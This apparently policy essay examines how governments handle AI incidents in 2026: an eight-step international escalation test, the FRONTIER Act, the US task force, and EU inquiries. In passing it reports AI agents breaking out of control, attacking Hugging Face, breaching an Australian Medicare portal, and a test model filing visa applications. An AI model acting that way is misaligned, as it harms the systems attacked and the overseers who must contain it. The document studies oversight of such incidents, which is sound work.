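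In its reply to the board, Utah says it consults medical specialists, public health experts and regulators, and invites the board to look at pilot data. It doesn't mention patients. NICE, the body that decides which treatments England's health service should fund, had a council of 30 members of the public for years to advise it on value judgements like this one. Utah could ask a similar panel of patients, parents and pharmacists to hear the experts and recommend a maximum error rate.

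The panel should meet before the results arrive. People who have seen an error rate of 0.8 per cent will be tempted to choose a limit just above or below it, depending on whether they like the product. The agency should still make the final decision, and publish its reasons if it doesn't follow the panel's advice.

### When an incident should involve other governments

Utah can settle the rules for a pilot inside its own borders, but an AI agent can break into a system on another continent. In April 2026, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* proposed a sequence of tests for when an incident needs several governments. There are three possible outcomes: escalation, which mobilises an international response; an alert, which shares information or offers support; and no action. An official would go through eight steps:

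1. If AI was not a cause, take no action. If its role is unclear, keep the case open while someone investigates.
2. If the incident falls in an excluded domain, take no action. The proposal itself excludes none.
3. Escalate at once if a model has given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment, or if the developer cannot confirm that it can correct or shut down its system.
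4. Look for related incidents and add their harm together. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, 60 for similar uses or users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. Escalate if any type of harm reaches level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale.
6. Escalate if there is confirmed harm in two or more countries. Also escalate if harm is spreading across a border and is irreversible or needs action abroad to contain it. If it is spreading across a border but neither condition applies, issue an alert.
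7. Escalate if the incident is contained but has done permanent damage with consequences for other countries.
8. Issue an alert if someone narrowly averted severe harm and the same failure could affect other developers or countries.

The proposal's strength is that its third step does not require an injury. Its authors tried the steps on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action. They chose the cases and applied the steps themselves, so the exercise is better at exposing weak wording than at showing that other officials would reach the same decisions.

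It did expose some problems. The paper excludes no domain, yet it discards a military targeting case under a military exclusion. It also gives two different reasons why the chatbot Grok's mass production of sexualised images would lead to escalation. In one passage, the reason is the total severity; in another, the case never reached level 4 and escalated because it crossed borders. Two governments using these steps in a hurry could easily disagree.

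Continuing harms are even harder to handle. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. These users live in many countries, so the sixth step would call for escalation every week. The paper recommends setting a baseline and reacting to abnormal changes, as financial regulators do with fraud losses. For example, a company with 800 million weekly users might have to notify governments if the share stayed above 0.10 per cent (800,000 people, up from 560,000) for four weeks.

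In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado leave open who should run the process, but stress that the triggers work only if whoever applies them has the data. A developer can recognise a technical fault that recurs in its own systems, but only a central body with reports from several companies can reliably find the same behaviour in different companies' models.

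OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal, for example, would probably lead to no action on its own once the agent had stopped, because the known harm was in one country and was not severe. If an official combined it with the summer's other break-outs within 90 days, the cases would escalate because together they involved harm in more than one country. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government could have made that connection from its own records. A workable arrangement would have national regulators handle the immediate triggers and a shared secretariat look for patterns.

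### What followed the disclosures of 2026

Governments took many actions on AI between July and December 2026, most of them after a company or victim had disclosed an incident. The disclosures didn't necessarily cause those actions. If a government had already drafted a measure, the disclosure could have affected only its timing or details. A causal link is more likely if the measure addresses the disclosed failure or if officials cite that failure.

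| Government action | What came before it | Likely effect of the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, introduced 23 July | OpenAI's admission on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Small; most of the bill came from a draft published on 4 June |
| EU requests to more than 30 AI providers, 24 August | The attack and OpenAI's notice to the AI Office | Moderate; the power to send them began on 2 August under existing law, but questions about containment fit the attack |
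| EU investigation of OpenAI | The same notice | Strong; the investigation is about the attack |
| Executive order and accord with companies, 29 September | A summer of break-outs | Plausible but unproven |
| Federal task force, announced 4 October | The break-outs, and a meeting between President Trump and company leaders | Uncertain |
| Task force's warning about late notification, October | Anthropic's disclosure that a test model had filed visa applications | Strong for the warning, weak for the task force itself |

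The core of the FRONTIER Act came from its sponsors' June draft, written before OpenAI's admission. The bill is the easiest to misread as a response to that admission because two members of the House introduced it, with four co-sponsors from both parties, two days later. The sponsors did shorten the incident-reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, and news of the attack may have encouraged that change or hurried the introduction.

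Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, also before the attack. The bill would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and committee chairs about the most serious ones, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The evidence would reach people who can change the law, but they would have no duty to act on it.

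The FRONTIER Act goes further. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company, after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The act also has a good review clause, under which a provisional order would last 45 days, a final one would last 90, and each renewal would need a fresh finding.

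However, the threshold for reporting is far lower than the threshold for emergency action. A developer would have to report a break-out that hurt nobody, but the secretary could use the emergency power only for a danger on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. For anything smaller, the secretary could file the report and take no action. The bill requires outside verifiers to refer imminent dangers to the secretary, but only the roughly five largest developers would have to retain one. Requiring the secretary to publish a response to each serious report would fill part of the gap.

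The bill would also replace state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, so California could lose its own source of evidence before the federal government has shown it can act on the federal reports. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

The White House has so far preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice-president praised this approach on the day of the order and accord. Stan adds that Trump has called the accord "morally binding". A company that breaks a moral promise may be embarrassed, but a regulator cannot fine it for doing so.

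The task force followed within a week. Trump announced it after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The companies' wishes may therefore have shaped it as much as the incidents did.

At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the White House's AI task force adopted its charter and started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. It also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). A deadline and a commissioned report are two ways to turn evidence into decisions. The task force could add a third by saying now what it will recommend if the advisers conclude that companies cannot reliably contain their models.

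### Whether publicity did the work

A sceptic could argue that the reporting laws had little to do with any of this. According to state officials, California's law did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and the reporting duties in New York and Illinois had not begun. The break-outs became public anyway. In March 2026, before the summer's incidents, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) examined how a crisis could lead governments to coordinate.

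For the United States, this reading fits the record better than the view that reporting laws prompted the federal response. Anthropic told the government about the visa applications, although no reporting law appears to have required it, and the task force then issued its warning. No known federal action began with a state report, but California keeps incident reports confidential, so its law may have had effects that outsiders cannot see.

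This reading fits Europe less well. OpenAI notified the AI Office as well as the public, and the office could open an investigation and demand documents under threat of a fine. Newspapers could have pressed OpenAI to answer questions, but they could not have compelled it to. Publicity probably explains much of the timing of government action in 2026, but what governments could do depended more on their legal powers. The American exception is the Federal Trade Commission, which used an older consumer-protection power to demand documents.

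Publicity is also an unreliable way for governments to learn about AI harms. Hugging Face could detect an intruder and had strong reasons to disclose it. But discrimination by a biased model often stays hidden, and a slow rise in psychological harm involves no single event for newspapers to report. Governments that wait for publicity will learn mostly about sudden incidents with an identifiable victim.

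The sceptic's case can be tested better from January 2027, when reporting duties begin in New York and Illinois. If either state opens an inquiry or changes a rule because of an incident the press has not yet covered, its reporting law will have achieved something that publicity did not. Outsiders will be able to check this only if the state publishes the dates when it received the report and when it acted.
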